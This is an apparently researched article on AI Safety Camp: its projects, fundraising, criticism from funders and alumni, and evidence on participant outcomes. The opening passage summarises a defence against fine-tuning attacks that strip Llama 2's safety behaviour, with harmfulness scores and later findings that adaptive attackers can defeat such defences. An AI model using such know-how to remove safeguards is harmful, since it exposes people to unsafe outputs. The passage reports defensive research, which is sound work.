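They tested this on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier then scored how harmful its replies were. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attack and 0.73 after the strongest version of it. With the new defence, the score after the same attack was only 0.12. Extra safety training gave no protection (0.74), and neither did the new defence without its noise term (0.77). This is convincing evidence that the defence depends on its noise term, at least against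 the attacks they tried.

The defence is less reliable against other attacks, and Rosati and colleagues themselves found conditions in which it was ineffective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists important limitations of the method and suggests that defences of this type may share a weakness against attackers who adapt. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by varying the attacks on related methods, since a real attacker can choose data and training settings that the defender did not expect. Rosati's team helped to define the problem and made one kind of attack much harder, but developers still cannot rely on such a defence when releasing a model.

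### Governing access and softening the economic shock

Another way to stop people from retraining a model is to never give them a copy. Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari's project would keep a powerful model in isolated hardware that answers only requests with a valid cryptographic signature. Under a policy-based signature scheme, users can sign a request only if it satisfies rules fixed in advance. This would make it harder for an insider to bypass the rules and easier for an auditor to check that the system had followed them. But the cryptography can only enforce the rules, and somebody still has to write ones that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Tiwari wanted team members who knew text classification methods, and mistakes in classification would carry over into the rules.

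The project's post, "'Open Source AI' is a lie, but it doesn't have to be", discusses openly released models. Companies often call a model open source when they release its weights (the numbers that training produces) but not the data and code that others would need to reproduce it. Tiwari's scheme could not protect such a model, because anyone can download the weights and run them without a signature.

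Jonathan Claybrough's project on economic safety nets started from the possibility that companies will deploy AGI. Claybrough wanted economists and AI specialists to model the effects on jobs and incomes, and to design policies that would soften the disruption. The team at least drafted its results. Linsefors's rule required only that a project have a believable way to reduce some large-scale harm from AI, so this one could qualify even though it does nothing to make AGI controllable.

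### The unconference

Linsefors also led a project in the general area, which aimed to find two people to take over the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event where participants run the sessions. Linsefors had a format that worked and offered to teach it, but warned applicants that "you will do all the work". Discussions at the 2023 unconference were among the reasons Heitzig moved SatisfIA, another project in the area, from learning algorithms to planning, where the research went much better.

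The next Virtual AI Safety Unconference took place on 23–26 May 2024, a month after the camp's final presentations. Its organisers reported in *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* that it had 40 sessions and 400 registrations, up from about 280 the year before. Only about 60 to 100 people took part actively. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, paid for extra organiser time and a $2,000 prize for the ten best sessions. AI Safety Camp paid some of the team's stipends.

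Nineteen people answered the survey. Twelve thought the event was somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, four thought it was significantly better, two called it a game changer, and one called it a waste of time. With so few replies, the results are weak evidence about the other participants. The organisers considered the event worthwhile overall, but they thought their system for matching participants had been weak and wanted more senior researchers next time. Participants voted to award prizes to, among others, Steve Omohundro for a session on provably safe AI and Ellen for one on why AGI cannot be controlled.

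## Objections from funders and alumni, and the evidence on them

AISC9 had been running for less than two weeks when Remmelt and Linsefors published their appeal on 24 January 2024. They wrote that they could not afford to work unpaid again, and that without donations there would be no tenth edition. They were raising money on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to a project and get it back if the project misses its minimum. The minimum was $28K, enough to pay two organisers for two months, and five donors had pledged $7K. Linsefors warned that if they raised only $28K, they would try to run some kind of camp, but Linsefors would probably quit afterwards.

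The campaign succeeded, though the organisers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks. Ellen put the total at $65.5K, plus $7.5K from other private donors, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the page for the next fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's "speculation grantors", who can make small grants on their own judgement, gave $30K, but the fund made no main grant. The fund told the organisers that about 100 projects were competing for less money than before. In mid-2024 Ellen announced that they had found enough money for back pay as well as salaries for the tenth edition, so the two organisers seem to have eventually been paid for AISC9.

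Private donors had saved a programme that the large grant-makers mostly avoided. In the discussion under the appeal, Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that funders had a good reason to avoid the camp at more than 30%. He asked whether anyone had written the case against it, and over the next year several people did.

### Research and advocacy in one camp

In early 2025, a former participant who had founded AI safety and effective altruism groups in Hungary wrote an essay on why the camp struggled to raise money. The essayist admired the camp's track record but thought its structure put donors off by asking them to support both technical research and advocacy, when many would pay for only one. The essayist also thought government employees might find it risky to lead a project at an organisation that hosted protest work, and suggested raising money for research and advocacy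 separately or moving the advocacy into a separate organisation.

Ellen replied that separate fundraising could split the camp into factions, and did not want one organiser to earn less than another because donors preferred the other's area. Under AI Safety Camp's funding case for the eleventh edition, Ellen added that organisers spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for every team. This is a good reason not to divide salaries by area, but a weaker one for not dividing stipends. Ellen considered earmarking stipends burdensome but did not rule it out. In January 2025 AI Safety Camp offered donors of more than $15K, but not smaller donors, a choice of what to fund.

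The camp lost some support because of its breadth. Austin Chen gave $1,000 towards the eleventh edition but hesitated to give much more, partly because of the work to stop AI. Chen disliked the polarisation it caused and thought getting AGI sooner might even be good. In January 2025, one alumnus wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, that the camp's anti-AI initiatives made it "a probable net negative", despite the value of its technical research. Such comments don't show how much money the camp lost.

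The technical projects could also deter donors. Ellen gave Chen two reasons not to donate. Some of the projects might help companies make dangerous systems look safe, Ellen said, and some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Peter Barnett, who took part in the camp in 2021, worried about the 2024 restriction area in particular. Three of its four projects involved communication, politics or advocacy, and Barnett feared they would make people in AI safety look uninformed or careless. Barnett also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual the area's views were within the field. Barnett wanted the teams to study a question before campaigning on it, and suggested a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall.

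Ellen answered that each project had a narrow scope. For example, one would assess campaigns to send messages to Congress, but would not run one. Ellen had still been unsure about that project, and agreed to it only on the condition that its lead recruit people experienced in policy communication.

The teams' later actions mostly support Ellen. Tristan Williams's team wrote its report on Congress and stopped there. Marcel Mir, a law graduate, joined a 2024 project on disclosing training data, apparently the one Ellen led on data laundering. According to Mir, the team developed a technical way to meet the EU AI Act's dataset transparency requirements and submitted it to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. That is close to what Barnett had asked for. In a later call for project leads, AI Safety Camp also required that anyone proposing a project to stop harmful AI have either experience overseeing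 similar work or a solid plan for recruiting people with that experience.

### Ellen's judgement

Some critics did not object to stopping AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, called the idea "pretty reasonable and good" in January 2025. Habryka declined to support the camp mainly because of Ellen, who Habryka said kept making incomprehensible arguments and stated wrong conclusions with great confidence. Otherwise, Habryka would have considered covering the whole funding gap.

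Kwa had raised the same concern a year earlier. Ellen had been sharing Forrest Landry's writing on why AGI cannot be controlled. Kwa was 90% sure this writing was "obvious crankery" and cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought most scientists would agree. Kwa reasoned that if Ellen could not tell good research from bad, this mattered for a camp with many conceptual projects, because such projects have few experiments to correct a mistake.

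Ellen conceded that some of the posts had been too unpolished to share, and that it would have been better to wait for one clear explanation. But Ellen thought people were dismissing the argument on first impressions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Landry $170K, and Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument. Ellen wrote that even someone 95% sure the argument was unsound should care about the 5% chance that it was sound. Kwa replied that the writing was too hard to follow to be worth the time. Habryka later said that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback.

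The quality of Landry's argument does not settle whether Ellen could run a good camp. The best evidence on this comes from Lucius Bushnaq, who had debated the argument with Ellen and found it unconvincing. He still called the 2022 edition fantastic, though Ellen was already posting such material while it ran. He gave €5K before the January 2024 appeal and $5,500 towards the eleventh edition.

Linsefors pointed out that most projects were in the other area, where Ellen had no say over admissions. By January 2025, Ellen had not accepted any project that Linsefors would have rejected. Linsefors also credited Ellen with keeping the programme going while other organisers came and went, and estimated that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of shutting down each year.

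Habryka also considered the camp's culture and who would apply. In three or four conversations, Habryka had heard people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. Linsefors doubted that this had much effect, and the number of applications supports that view. Ellen reported 405 for the tenth edition, 65% more than the year before. But applications could have risen overall even if fewer came from experienced researchers who know Ellen's reputation, and those were the people Habryka had talked to.

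The essayist had guessed that funding the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of Ellen's public positions. The head of Open Philanthropy's team for building capacity on global catastrophic risks, who had evaluated the camp, replied that the organisers' involvement in Stop AI protests did not factor into the decision to refuse funding. The evaluator added that such involvement alone was unlikely to weigh much against any AI safety training programme, but did not give the actual reasons for the refusal. Ellen's explanation was that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programmes, some of which favour "highly talented" young people, and that criticising the funder online had probably not helped.

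### The standard of the projects

Habryka had already reviewed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, and described the review in the LessWrong discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's 2024 appeal. Habryka found almost none of the research leads or their plans exciting, and thought the leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams, but recommended funding nothing because there were so few. Habryka gave little weight to the success of earlier camps because the leads now shaped the projects.

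Habryka thought this review was about the 2023 online camp. Its description of a camp moving towards research leads fits that edition, which was the first to use them. But Ellen read the review as a fuller version of an earlier reply, in which Habryka was not very interested in most of the projects or in the "do not build uncontrollable AI" area. AISC9 was the first edition to have that area, so the earlier reply was about AISC9. The longer review may have been about either edition, or Habryka may have been remembering both.

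In either case, Habryka was judging plans before the teams had done the work. Later grants give a rough idea of how the projects turned out. Ellen listed about $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp, and two projects received almost two thirds of it:

| Project | Edition | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI, which became the AI Standards Lab | 2023 | $594K |
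| Research on why AGI cannot be controlled | 2022 | $305K |
| Data disclosure | 2024 | $10K |
| Virtual AI Safety Unconference | 2024 | $10K |

The 2023 project's funders included Open Philanthropy, which gave it $200K after refusing to fund the camp itself. The camp can start projects that demanding funders want to support, but these were a small minority, as Habryka also found. The list included less from AISC9, whose teams had finished only months earlier. Grants are also an imperfect measure of quality, since the second-largest total went to the line of research that Kwa and Habryka rejected.

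Kwa looked at publications instead, and found that only two of the papers in the camp's funding case were from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. Kwa also compared a post from an earlier camp with one of Kwa's own. The camp's post seemed slightly worse to Kwa, who estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, compared with nine for Kwa's. A member of the team thought 12 to 15 was more accurate, and said the team members were beginners working part-time who had spent much of that time learning.

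Linsefors's main reply was that researchers disagree about which projects are good. A reviewer who likes only a few may be right, but another reviewer would pick a different few. Linsefors also noted that Habryka had stopped recommending grants to the camp when funding for AI safety fell sharply. Since more people wanted to work on AI safety than there were places for them, even a mediocre project could teach someone more than they would learn alone.

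The essayist thought weak projects did more damage than this, because they discouraged good researchers from leading projects alongside them. Linsefors answered that well-known researchers could find collaborators elsewhere and that the camp was for projects that would not otherwise happen. The project on Congress is an example. Its leader, Williams, probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, which the essayist had held up as a model, but the camp judged the application largely on the idea.

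Chris Leong, who had been a participant and a project lead, valued the camp but wanted it to select projects more strictly. Leong thought it was expecting too much to leave the choice to newcomers, who are the least able to tell which projects are worthwhile. Linsefors replied that every project already had to explain convincingly how it would have an impact. Newcomers still have to judge which of the accepted explanations is most likely to be right.

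### How many participants become researchers

If the camp mainly trains people, the best measure of it is what they do afterwards. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin estimated for Arb Research, a consultancy, that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12–30K per new researcher.

A survey of participants from all the camps got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. Satisfied alumni may be more likely to answer, so the researchers also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field.

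To estimate the cost, they assumed 100 participants a year and used the lowest and highest budgets that the camp's organisers had proposed:

| Yearly budget | Cost per researcher if 5% convert | If 10% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60K | $12K | $6K |
| $300K | $60K | $30K |

The published range of $12–30K comes from the two middle results, and the full range is $6–60K. Under the most pessimistic reading of the survey, the camp converted nobody who failed to reply, and the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. At that rate, the same budgets imply about $37K to $187K per researcher.

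The organisers commissioned the study for $10K. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp, and the study presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Sam Holton, who had no such connection, led the investigation, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Ellen agreed that readers should take the result "with a grain of salt". The count of eight is still useful because it rests on publication records that anyone can check. It is much harder to know whether those eight people would have entered the field anyway, since everyone who applies is already interested in AI safety.

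These figures don't cover AISC9, which had only just begun when the study came out. The 101 people attended between 2020 and 2022, before research leads ran the projects. AISC9 was much larger than those camps and required as little as five hours of work a week. The evidence on AISC9 comes mostly from testimonials on a fundraising page, where satisfied alumni are the most likely to write. Williams reported that two team members had gone from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, and that at least one called the project a significant part of the reason. Mir was about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels and described the camp as a way into AI governance.

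Holton and Yagudin did not try to assess the quality of anyone's research. Kwa considered this a serious gap, because a few researchers probably account for most of the field's progress. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and pointed to the camp's most successful alumni, but was unsure how far they would have got without the camp.

### The comparison with MATS

Kwa's other argument was that the best applicants now went to MATS, a selective, full-time programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but argued that this would make the camp pointless only if top talent were all that mattered and MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting. Some people attend the camp first and get into MATS later.

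Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, had done both MATS and the 2021–22 edition of the camp. MATS had the greater impact, but Hobbhahn guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp and, at a guess, $50,000 at MATS. Those figures make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. Nobody in the discussion could say how much each programme spent per researcher it added to the field, and Holton and Yagudin had no comparable data for MATS.

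A representative of MATS commented under their study that such a figure might be misleading, because MATS mostly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway and accepted about 15% of applicants. At AISC9, project leads accepted 65% of those who applied by the deadline. The representative also credited the camp with helping several MATS alumni learn to lead research. This suggests that the two programmes complement each other, as does a LessWrong commenter's point that MATS asks applicants about previous research experience, which they have to get somewhere.

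### Later fundraisers and the state of the programme

The camp needed emergency funding again a year later. On 21 January 2025, Remmelt posted an appeal titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'". The camp had raised $6K and needed $15K by 1 February. The $15K would have supported ten projects without a full programme, while $40K would have paid for an edition with 25 projects. The camp eventually raised $45,115 against a goal of $300,000.

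Most of that goal was for stipends, which made up 76% of the full budget. Linsefors agreed with a commenter that the stipends provided not much more than 20% of the camp's value. The essayist had advised dropping them, and a commenter under the essay thought that such a large goal made small donations seem pointless. Linsefors then stopped organising, tired of running the same event, and Robert Kralisch took over the technical projects. The camp scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026.

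Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* set a fundraising minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, and the camp's separate donation page showed $20,000 raised towards a goal of $110,000. The organisers still hoped to hire someone to replace Linsefors. In their March appeal, they promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which partly answers Habryka and Leong. They also planned to start more projects to slow AI development, so donors who disliked the camp's breadth had no new reason to give.

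In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they explained that many other funders now supported AI safety and that they had more valuable things to do than review grants. Up to three quarters of the remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a grant-making scheme that Habryka started and whose first round he will take part in. The rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds describes as tolerant of failure and open to individuals and new projects, with typical grants of $10K to $150K. That could suit teams from the camp better than the camp itself, which needs money for the same salaries every year.

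By late 2026, AI Safety Camp had held eleven editions. Its organisers, Ellen and Kralisch, had not publicly confirmed dates or a list of projects for the twelfth.
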